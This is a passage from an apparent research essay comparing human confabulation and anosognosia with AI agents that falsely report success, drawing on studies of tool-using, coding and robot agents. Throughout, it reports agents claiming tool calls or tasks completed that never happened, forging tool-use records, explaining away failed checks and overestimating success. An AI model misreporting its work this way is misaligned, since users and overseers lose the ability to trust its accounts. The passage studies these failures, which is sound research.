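The clearest evidence is of models reporting planned actions as completed ones. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. If a model wrote a tool call and its answer together instead of waiting for the result, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. In one set of tests, the nine proprietary models completed 469 tasks runs in which no tool was used. In 462 of these, the model had written a call and an answer together. A model judge classified 272 of the 469 answers as reporting an action or result as though a tool had run.

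The behaviour depended heavily on the model and the software. By a cautious count, GPT-4o never invented a result in these tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of runs. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in tool-call format.

Gurram's results show that a model can report a tool call that never ran as a completed action, but not that the model believed the call had run. A model that writes the call and the answer in one go may just be writing out how such an exchange normally continues. The models are also old by current standards, and software that stops a model after each call would prevent this error.

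Better software would not stop an agent from making a tool call and assuming that it worked. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for claims to have completed steps that never happened. It suggests that they can arise when a tool has changed since the model's training and the agent wrongly assumes that an outdated call succeeded. The Qwen3 model in Advani's study similarly told customers that their requests had gone through, on the grounds that they should have. This closely resembles a person assuming that the door is locked because they always lock it.

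An agent may also copy the format of a record without doing the work it describes. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of a company that makes AI tools for programmers, describes a coding agent that claimed to have closed an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) without calling any tool. This happened only in long sessions, where the software had condensed the earlier history. The developers suspected that the agent was losing track of what it had done and what it had only described, so they added a line to each condensed entry listing the tools it had used. The agent then began to write these lines itself without calling the tools, and nothing in its history distinguished the false entries from the true ones.

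Cavale gives no counts and describes no controlled comparison, so this is an anecdote about one system. If it is accurate, an agent can make false reports by imitating earlier records, not necessarily because it misjudged what it had done. A model continues patterns in its context, so a history full of lines recording completed work makes another such line more likely.

Condensed histories could mislead an agent even without imitation. When the context is nearly full, most widely used coding agents have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the original and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. A summary might keep "ran the tests" but omit that the test command failed. If the agent then reported that the tests had passed, it could not tell from its context that the report was false.

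*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that an agent's goal and progress survived compaction, but that of the three rules it was supposed to follow, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that agents treated the summarising model's guesses as facts, just like information from tools. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a particular entry in the summary. An agent that acts on a false entry would probably also repeat it to the user, but these failures were wrong actions rather than false reports.

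Models don't always invent information they have lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, condensed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 questions correctly and said that the information for the other 12 was gone. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude could notice that those facts were missing, while a summary such as "ran the tests" leaves no obvious gap. Such summaries could plausibly cause false reports, but no experiment has shown that they do.

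The same is true of claims that an agent receives from a subagent and passes on unchecked. The nearest evidence is a problem that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls "authority collapse". In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim when it condensed its memories but dropped the source's limits on using it. Labelling each memory with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. But those labels show what an agent may do with a claim, and a claim from an authorised source can still be false.

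Smyth and colleagues' experiment with subagents is weak evidence that this confusion is uncommon, because explicit overclaims made up a smaller share of incomplete reviews when agents had to delegate.

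## Failing to check an answer before giving it

Wrong memories often come to mind. Someone returning to a car park may first think of the space they used yesterday, but they usually realise the mistake before they set off. Perhaps a theory of confabulation needs to explain only why a patient fails to reject a false memory, not why he retrieves it. Moscovitch and another psychologist, Asaf Gilboa, have proposed that confabulating patients do not properly check what they retrieve.

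### How people reject a wrong memory

In their theory, the strategic-retrieval account, remembering starts with a cue, such as a question, which brings up several candidate memories. According to Gilboa's *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009), a fast, preconscious "feeling of rightness" should then let some candidates through and stop others. A slower, conscious check compares the remaining candidates with other things the person knows, and a further process controls whether the person acts on the memory. Gilboa thinks that a patient confabulates only when several processes go wrong together, which would explain why many people with poor memories never confabulate.

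HW's claim that he had been married for four months illustrates how this might happen. The claim should have felt wrong to him, and if it didn't, he should have rejected it when he thought of his grown children. His replies to Moscovitch suggest that he could see when his statements conflicted. But he kept the false claim and resolved the conflicts by inventing further details, such as an invalid first marriage.

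Schnider's theory of reality filtering concerns memories that have nothing to do with the present. The strategic retrieval theory applies to any memory, so it predicts that confabulating patients will also make mistakes about stories unconnected with their own lives. In 2006, Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues compared patients with and without confabulation after an aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery. The patients took versions of the repeated-pictures test, recounted events from their own lives, and retold well-known fairy tales and Bible stories. Confusing old pictures with current ones did not reliably distinguish the two groups. The confabulating patients also added false details to the familiar stories, which is hard to explain by confusion about time. The study was small, though, and a patient could have both a faulty filter and poor checking.

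### False premises that patients know to be false

A patient who retells a story badly may have searched his memory poorly or failed to check what he found. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reduced the need to search by giving people statements to accept or reject. One statement was that Moses brought two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Healthy people often accept this even though they know it was Noah, an error psychologists call a semantic illusion.

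The researchers varied how close in meaning the wrong word was to the right one. Moses is close to Noah because both are Old Testament figures, while a name from outside the Bible would be much easier to catch. Everyone in the study made more errors on statements where the two words were closely related. Brain-damaged patients, whether or not they confabulated, accepted more of these statements than healthy people did. But only the confabulators also accepted unusually many statements in which the wrong word was unrelated to the right one.

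Spotting a near miss takes careful comparison, but an unrelated name should seem wrong immediately. The confabulators' extra errors therefore suggest that the early feeling of rightness had failed, and the researchers interpret these errors using a model with two checking processes. The evidence is indirect, because the test records which statements people accept but not how they come to accept them.

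The two processes may not be so clearly separate, even in healthy people. Three experiments reported in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) require a revision of the usual view, which is that people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took don't sense that anything is wrong, and that only slow thought could correct them.

### The objection from executive function

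Slow checking seems to depend on executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress habitual responses. Damage to the frontal lobes often impairs these abilities, so confabulating patients should do badly on tests of them. Schnider cites some evidence that they do. In several cases executive functions recovered as confabulation stopped, and some studies of mixed groups of patients have found a link. But patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on these tests than equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. Studies of Alzheimer's disease also suggest that confabulation and executive functions are unrelated.

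These results are strong evidence against the idea that amnesia and a general frontal impairment are enough to cause confabulation. They are weaker evidence against the strategic retrieval theory, because tests of planning or word fluency do not measure the preconscious feeling of rightness about a memory. But this also makes the theory harder to refute, because unless researchers can measure that feeling separately, they can explain any confabulation by saying the feeling failed.

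Another possibility is that patients can still check their answers but don't. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* argues for this because patients improved within three weeks, too quickly to have regained an ability they had lost entirely. People tend to check a memory when they feel uncertain or when two candidates compete. Confabulating patients usually feel sure, so nothing prompts them to check. Executive tests explicitly require effort, which may be why some of these patients do as well on them as other amnesics.

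### Agents that do not look

An AI agent, too, may fail to check its work, or may check it and ignore the result. The instructions for classifying failures in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) distinguish between agents that ran no substantive check, agents whose own check wrongly passed, and agents that saw their check fail but declared the job done anyway.

*RUIBench* (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex control robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. The most common problem was that the agents didn't look at the scene again before claiming completion, which was true of 69.7% of Claude Code's false claims and 92.1% of Codex's. Often they didn't need another look to detect the failure. A separate judge, given only the final images the agent had already received, recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims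 and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge had an easier job because it had nothing else to do, but the agents clearly had usable evidence.

Telling the agents when an individual action had failed only slightly reduced the share of failed runs they reported as complete, from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can close its gripper correctly and still leave the object on the table, so an agent told that each movement worked must still check the result.

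A clear signal of failure matters more when the failure concerns what the agent is reporting. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents honestly reported a failed tool when their input included a notice of the failure, and invented values mostly when they had to infer it. This resembles the idea that people check a memory only when something makes them doubt it. But an explicit notice isn't always enough. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested were given one and still often claimed success when they had to choose from fixed options.

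### Checks that are too narrow, and checks that agents explain away

Many agents check something other than what they report. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents had to place data at a destination and confirm that it had arrived. One group of runs produced 21 false reports of completion. In five, the agent had confirmed only that the system accepted the transfer job, and the destination was still empty. Another five were much less serious errors, because the data arrived but missed the 30-second deadline.

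Coding agents provide similar examples. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstating a task's success. In 56 claims, the agent had inferred a further result from a completed step or a limited check. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The new default had no effect because the page still requested 100 results at a time.

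An agent that is asked to check its work may not run a suitable check. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues collected, one developer asked an agent to go through a job again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed. If the agent really ran the checks it described, it had some grounds for its claim, so this case resembles confabulation less than a claim made without any check does.

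More rarely, an agent finds the problem and explains it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 tasks that an agent running Kimi K3 had failed. In three, the agent noticed a discrepancy while checking its work, blamed it on a fault in its test setup, a problem it thought it had already fixed, or the existing behaviour of other software, and then stopped. The official tests later caught all three discrepancies.

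*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found both kinds of failure when models evaluated written solutions that had the right answer but faulty reasoning. In "blind endorsement", the model missed the flaw. In "forced rationalization", it noticed something odd and invented a justification, much as HW did with his first marriage. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and accepted the faulty reasoning. It's not clear that they would treat their own work the same way, but an agent could easily overlook a mistake in its program because the output is what it expected.

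### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Semantic illusions also occur in language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the question about Moses. Models have differed greatly in how well they handle false premises. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that a GPT model rejected 84% of them, while a Llama model accepted 50% and a Mistral model 92%. Those models are now old, but small models that run on a phone or laptop can still have the problem. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), one such model answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, although it hardly ever refused an answerable one.

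A model might accept a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact but fails to use it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried to separate these causes using ordinary trivia questions. They asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each question in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and the randomness of the output. They called a wrong answer to the original question a semantic illusion if the model got any other version right, and a confabulation if it never answered correctly and never expressed uncertainty.

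With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave a correct answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. Confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. So when the models lacked an accessible answer, they could usually express uncertainty at least once if the prompt invited them to.

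The two types of error also responded differently to correction. When the instructions did not mention uncertainty, seven methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. This supports the distinction, but one correct answer among dozens of attempts is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge. The median share of paraphrases that got a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

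Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge, which is close to gap-filling. The coding agent has the relevant knowledge, because the failed test command is in its context. If it would answer correctly when asked whether the tests had run, its false report would be closer to what they call a semantic illusion. Agents' false reports can therefore most resemble the clinical disorder in cases that Kim and colleagues would not call confabulation.

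### Whether models register their own errors

If a model's confidence fell when it made a mistake, the drop could prompt it to check its answer, as a feeling of uncertainty does in people. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent attempted each task. A second agent running the same model could read the finished code but not run it, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

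| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates were little better than guessing at distinguishing successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Overconfidence would matter less if the estimates were reliably lower for failures, because a company could then send the doubtful cases to a person. Agents that saw only the task and the original code did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it required a precise setting that the agent couldn't look up. After seeing a neat but incorrect solution, a reviewer put the chance at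 82%.

When agents did express doubt, it did not reliably distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to assess their work partway through the tasks. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it dropped for successful attempts as well as failed ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with each of the three methods used to obtain the estimates. This is consistent with Advani's finding that agents used confident language whether or not their actions had worked.

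A model's internal activity can contain better information than its answers. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the numbers inside the model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compared probes with the models' own judgements of whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of all cases the probe was right and the model wrong, so the probes recovered the correct verdict in nearly two-thirds of the cases the models got wrong. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in most of its tests, probes estimated hidden facts in a game more accurately than the models' stated estimates did.

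Probes can also predict that an agent will fail. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on two small models reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round of a text-based game. But a probe might succeed by recognising a difficult task, even if nothing inside the model indicates a mistake. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer, account for much of the success reported for failure detectors. On their agent benchmark, internal activity still predicted failure better than length or wording did.

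A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Similarly, Schnider's patients could recognise pictures normally and still give false accounts of their day. Even information in a model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) gives an example in which someone asked a model "Are you sure?" after it had correctly answered option C. The model's reasoning reached C again, but it answered D.

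None of these probe studies examined an agent's final report. When an agent falsely says it ran the tests, its internal activity may still represent that it didn't. To find out, researchers would need to train a probe on true and false reports of running tests and check that the probe wasn't just detecting difficult tasks.

### Why longer reasoning may not help

Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find an error, as the slower check does in people, but the model may use it to support the answer it already has. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly confirm an answer when they go back over it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with its answers after full reasoning and found that it often repeated its initial mistake. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much a model could reason, and its results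 count against treating extra reasoning as careful deliberation.

Sometimes a model expresses more confidence in an answer without gaining any new information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b trying to date an event. The model begins with "maybe in 2005", later writes that it is fairly sure of 2005, and gives a wrong answer. In other cases, the model recalled or made up information that supported its first guess. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing when models worked on visual puzzles on a web page by clicking and dragging. Open-weight models that misread the picture early on rarely corrected themselves and described evidence that was not there.

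*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) suggests that having a model reason afresh helps more than telling it to check its earlier reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B reasoning that no longer fitted the current evidence. When the model continued from that reasoning, its answer followed the reasoning rather than the evidence in 72.2% of conflicts. Telling the model to verify the reasoning first barely changed the figure (73.6%). But when it reasoned afresh from the current evidence, with the old reasoning included only as notes that might be wrong, its answer followed the evidence 86.6% of the time.

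An agent that reviews its own work is usually in the worse of these positions, because its earlier claims are still in its context and it continues from them. The reviewers in Kaddour's study had not written the code, but asking them whether it was correct still seems to have led them to look for reasons to approve it. When Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs instead, the share of failed tasks that they confidently rated as successes fell from 72% to 45%. For example, one reviewer gave a small fix an 85% chance of being right, but a reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data one step further, found that another part of the program would drop it, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

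These reviewers took nearly twice as many steps, so some of the benefit may have come from extra work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, which made the model less confident but no better at telling good code from bad. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

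## Patients who say they have moved a paralysed limb

Patients can also falsely report something that should have happened a few seconds ago. Suppose a clinician asks a stroke patient with a paralysed left arm to touch the clinician's hand with that arm. The arm does not move, but when asked whether she has done it, the patient says yes. Of the clinical cases, this is the closest to an AI agent's false report of success, because the patient attempts a requested action, fails, and then says that it succeeded.

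Patients who say they have moved a paralysed limb have anosognosia for hemiplegia, which means they are unaware of paralysis on one side of the body. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named the condition in 1914. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reports that he concluded his patients were not pretending, and that he excluded people with dementia so that general confusion could not explain the cases. The usual cause is damage to the right half of the brain, most often from a stroke, which paralyses the left side of the body. Some patients accurately describe other complaints, such as back pain or a hernia, while insisting that the paralysed arm works or is only sprained.

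### How clinicians test for it

Clinicians start with general questions and become more specific. In the interview that Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) used for *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, the examiner asks why the patient is in hospital, then whether she can move her left arm. If she says she can, the examiner says, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" The patient scores 0 if she acknowledges the paralysis, 1 if she denies it but admits that she did not reach the hand, and 2 if she admits neither. A score of 1 or 2 counts as anosognosia.

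*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that estimates of how many patients have the condition range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on the method. The timing of the assessment matters because the condition usually fades within a few weeks, and a patient may answer correctly at one moment and wrongly a few moments later. Patients who hear the same questions repeatedly may also learn the expected answers.

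False claims of movement must be less common than these figures suggest. A patient who scores 1 has anosognosia but correctly reports that she failed to reach the hand. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, also note that not all patients with anosognosia feel the paralysed limb move. Similarly, an AI agent that wrongly believes it can do a task differs from one that falsely reports having done it.

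### A prediction reported as an event

The most influential explanation of these claims comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes the process in healthy people. When a person intends to reach for a cup, the brain works out a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict where the arm will go and how the movement will feel. A process called the comparator then checks this prediction against signals from the arm and eyes, which show what actually happened. If the two match, the person feels that they made the movement, while a mismatch acts as an error signal.

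The prediction is ready before the feedback arrives. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe awareness of moving as based mainly on the prediction, with feedback correcting it only when the mismatch is large. Healthy people overlook small mismatches. *The psychology of volition* describes an experiment in which people had to move a hand slightly to one side to make a cursor travel straight ahead, and did not notice the deviation if it was below about 15 degrees. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants who watched a virtual body said afterwards that they had drawn straight lines, as instructed, when they had drawn ellipses.

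On this account, a patient with a paralysed arm can still intend to raise it, and her brain still predicts the movement. Comparing that prediction with feedback from the arm should reveal that the arm did not move. If the comparison fails, the prediction goes uncorrected, and she experiences the movement as having happened.

Researchers disagree about why the comparison fails. The neuropsychologist Anna Berti and her colleagues think the brain damage has affected the comparator itself. Chris Frith and two colleagues proposed instead that the comparator lacks feedback, because the damage has cut off sensation from the arm or made the patient inattentive to that side. Kenneth Heilman suggested that the patient forms no intention to move, so the brain makes no prediction that would conflict with the arm's lack of movement. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou object that this could explain why a patient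 fails to discover her paralysis, but not why she says she has just moved.

### Whether patients really try to move

If Heilman is right, patients should show no sign of preparing to move the paralysed arm, and one patient showed none. When healthy people squeeze with one hand, the chest muscles on both sides contract, but neither side contracted when this man tried to squeeze with his weak hand. He may not have been a clear case, though, because the published description suggests that he could squeeze a little. Berti's team later recorded muscle activity at the back of another patient's neck. The muscle on the left side contracted when they asked the patient to reach with the paralysed left arm, as it did in a healthy person.

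Jenkinson and two colleagues tested planning without requiring movement. They showed people a handle painted half pink and half yellow and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it with the left hand. Since the two hands are mirror images, the researchers could check the answers against how people grasped a real handle with the right hand. The answers matched about 80% of the time in both the eight patients with anosognosia and the ten who knew they were paralysed. The 22 healthy participants did better, but since the two patient groups did about equally well, poor planning cannot explain why only one of them was unaware of the paralysis.

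These studies show that at least some patients can plan a movement. *The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested whether intending to move also produces the false claim of having moved. The researchers studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without it. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. In some trials the researchers told patients to move the hand, in others patients expected an experimenter to move it, and in others they expected no movement. The researchers then asked, "Did your left hand move?"

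When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that it had moved, but only if they had intended to move it themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could report that it had not moved. Therefore, neither inattention to the left side nor a general inability to notice contradictions can explain their errors in this experiment.

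The result comes from only eight patients and needs support from other experiments. The false answers might also reflect a motive rather than a faulty comparison, since a patient might find it easier to admit that the experimenter had failed to move her hand than that she had failed to move it herself.

That motive would not easily explain what happens to the other hand. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become ovals, because the plans for the two hands interfere with each other. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, asked blindfolded patients to draw lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the paralysed left one. In three patients with anosognosia, the lines became oval to about the same degree as in ten healthy people who really moved both hands. This did not happen in five patients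 who knew they were paralysed, or in two who could move the left hand but rarely used it. When asked to rate how well they had done, healthy people gave themselves a 4, the patients who knew they were paralysed gave themselves a 0, and the three with anosognosia gave themselves 3, 4 and 4.

Timing shows a similar effect. A healthy person who reaches for a large, near target with one hand slows down if the other hand is reaching for a small, distant one. In *Temporal coupling due to illusory movements in bimanual actions*, Pia, Garbarini and colleagues (2013) found the same slowing in patients who were unaware that the hand assigned the small, distant target was paralysed. Patients who knew they were paralysed did not slow down.

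A wish to appear healthy might lead someone to say that a paralysed hand has moved, but it is unlikely to bend a line drawn by the other hand or delay that hand's movement by the right amount. The patients must have had an active plan for the paralysed hand. However, this evidence comes from only three people in the drawing experiment and one in the reaching experiment. The patients in the drawing experiment also wore blindfolds, so their results provide little evidence about why patients ignore visual feedback. There is therefore better evidence for an intact intention than for a damaged comparator.

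### What patients seem to know

Some patients who deny that they are paralysed nevertheless stay in bed, as if they knew they could not walk. Others admit the paralysis and then try to get up. Researchers use the term "implicit awareness" for knowledge of the paralysis that shows in a patient's behaviour but not in what the patient says. Patients with anosognosia also respond more slowly to words related to paralysis, which suggests that these words have special significance for them.

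The wording of a question can affect how much awareness a patient shows. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a study in which some patients overestimated how well they could walk, but gave a more realistic answer when the examiner asked, in effect, "How well could I walk if I were in your state?" Both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's condition. Some patients also acknowledged more when asked about the arm as if it were a disobedient child ("Is it ever naughty?") than when asked whether either arm was weak.

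Trying to move can also help patients become aware of their paralysis. A 27-year-old man with a head injury had been unaware of his paralysis for more than a year. When an examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained and said in surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his awareness did not last. In another study, doctors used a drug to produce temporary paralysis and anosognosia in four people awaiting epilepsy surgery. Three became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move, and the fourth did so after trying to move and seeing the result.

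Besharati and colleagues improved awareness without mentioning the arm. They gave eleven patients with anosognosia and ten without it an easy sentence-completion task with praise, then a harder one with criticism. Those with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis after the criticism, but not after the praise. Criticism of an unrelated task gives no information about whether an arm can move, so some of these patients must already have had information they were not using.

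In one case, a woman watched a video of herself failing the bedside test, and her unawareness of her paralysis ended at once and did not return. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that the video may have helped because she saw herself from outside and at a time when she was not trying to move. The comparator account can explain why the timing would matter, since without a current intention to move there is no prediction to override what she sees. But she said afterwards that she had kept hoping she could move, so emotion may also have played a part.

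A faulty comparator cannot explain all of this. It might make a patient miss a single failed movement, but she should still learn about her paralysis from falls, doctors, and weeks in bed. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou accept that patients who remain unaware despite this evidence must have another impairment. That impairment may be difficulty revising beliefs, and Besharati and colleagues think weak signals about the state of the body contribute to it.

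### Whether the claims are confabulations

Garbarini and colleagues write that anosognosia is more than "merely an inexplicable confabulation", because the supposed movement of the paralysed hand affects what the healthy hand does. Garbarini and Pia repeat the argument but also list confabulations among the symptoms that reflect a distorted picture of reality. The disagreement is partly about whether "confabulation" means only a false statement or also includes the false experience behind it.

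A sincere claim to have raised a paralysed arm is a confabulation, whatever its cause, if the term covers any false account given without intent to deceive. It is doubtful whether the claim qualifies if a confabulation has to be a false memory, because the patient seems to have experienced the movement at the time it was supposed to happen and so may not be misremembering anything. This also distinguishes her error from a failure of source monitoring, which is a mistake about a memory.

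Garbarini and Pia describe another group of patients, whose statements are easier to classify. These patients know that they are paralysed, but they mistake the examiner's hand for their own when it lies next to their left arm. When the examiner's hand drew circles, they said that they had drawn them, and the lines they were drawing with their own right hand became oval. Asked how a paralysed hand could do this, one replied, "I performed the movement with the power of my thought", and another suggested that the examiner might have helped. The patients had the false experience first and explained it when questioned, as HW did when he told Moscovitch that he had adopted his children.

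### Agents that report what they meant to do

An agent would fit the comparator account if it tried to do something, expected a certain result, and reported that expectation instead of the actual result. The best match so far is the models in Gurram's tests that wrote a tool call and its answer together. They reported a predicted result as a real one before any feedback had arrived to contradict it.

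Agents that act in a physical or simulated space seem closer to the patients, because they too must work out whether a movement succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 20 models control an agent in simulated houses through 1,000 short tasks, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. After each action the model saw one image from the agent's viewpoint but was not told whether the action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house.

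The share of tasks that ended in a false report of success varied widely among the ten models the researchers analysed in detail. It was 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the ten, between 65% and 88% of these false reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any object that mattered, much like the AppWorld agents that only looked things up.

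A model that reports success after making no progress resembles the patient who claims to have moved an arm that never left the bed, but the patient was trying to move it. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 tried to use an object that was out of reach only about 18 times per 100 tasks, so most of their false reports did not follow a failure of that kind. Some may have followed a blocked path or a click in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues say that a model may have misjudged the state of the house or used "success" as its default way to end a task. In the second case, the model would not have needed an intention or a prediction to report success.

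Another possibility is that the model perceives objects poorly. In one group of tasks, the agent only had to report whether a visible object was on or off, or open or closed, and Sonnet 4 succeeded in 45.6% of them. A model that can't tell whether a lamp is on will not notice that it failed to turn the lamp on. This resembles Frith's version of the account, in which the comparator lacks good feedback.

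Chen and colleagues then added two signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly completed and reported tasks rose by less than one point, and more of its runs ended with no report. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in more than half its tasks. The signals didn't show whether the task was finished, so the models still had to judge that from the images.

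Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave a simulated robot better feedback. Its tools returned text indicating whether each action had succeeded, and the agent could ask for a list of nearby objects and their locations. One task was to swap a mug and a cube, which required temporarily setting one of them down. At the end, the agent recorded whether the task had succeeded, and the researchers compared this record with the simulation.

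DeepSeek V3.1 completed the swap in 75.5% of 306 trials but recorded success in all of them, so about 75 of its reports were false. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% and Qwen3 Coder in 66.2%, and both recorded some failures as successes. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 of its trials, so it had no failures to misreport. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were compressed, which may have made them less reliable.

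Each tool message described a single action, but the final record covered the whole swap, so an agent could read every message correctly and still lose track of where the mug had ended up. In some trials, a model refused to begin because it treated the task as already complete. The swap always followed a tidying task that the robot had completed, so the earlier success may have misled the model. If so, its error is closer to that of Schnider's patients, who mistake the past for the present, than to that of a patient who claims to have moved a paralysed arm.

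False reports could also affect later attempts. The agent's own verdict went into a memory that it could search the next time it did the task. Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swap as these memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect this was because failures had been stored as successes.

In a third example, a web agent running Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a practice website. It entered the username and password and clicked the login button, and the page showed a "Logout" link. The agent correctly noted that this link meant the login had succeeded. Then it clicked the link and logged itself out. Its final report was, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." The same thing happened in 34 of 89 runs, although the rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions.

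The agent reported the outcome it was supposed to achieve, but it did not overlook the feedback. It named the link that showed it was logged out and treated it as proof that it was logged in. It may have reused its earlier sentence with one word changed to match the new page. The patients with the rubber hand said that a motionless hand had moved, whereas the agent's mistake was more like pointing to the motionless hand as evidence that it had moved.

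### Feedback that the agent can read

A stroke can remove feeling from an arm, draw attention away from that side of the body, and damage the areas that compare intended with actual movements. An AI agent's feedback, however, is usually intact, and the model can read an error message as easily as the user's request. Frith's explanation therefore applies to few agents outside settings where feedback is deliberately withheld, as it was by Chen and colleagues.

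Berti's explanation is harder to dismiss, because a broken comparator would fail even with perfect feedback. But AI models can often make the comparison when something directs them to it, so the ability seems to be present even if agents do not always use it. When a tester ended a web agent's session partway through the login task, which brought back the login page, a Mistral model detected and reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. In the robot tests described earlier, a separate judge recognised most of the failures from images the agents had already received.

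The patients in the rubber-hand experiment are the best clinical match for such agents. They could see that the hand was still, and they said so when someone else was supposed to move it. Their errors depended on having intended the movement themselves. None of the agent studies described here compared an agent's reports of its own failed actions with its reports of another agent's, which would test for the same pattern. Without that comparison, a false report shows that the agent stated the intended outcome, but not that the intention caused the error.

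## Confabulation, lying and reports shaped by training

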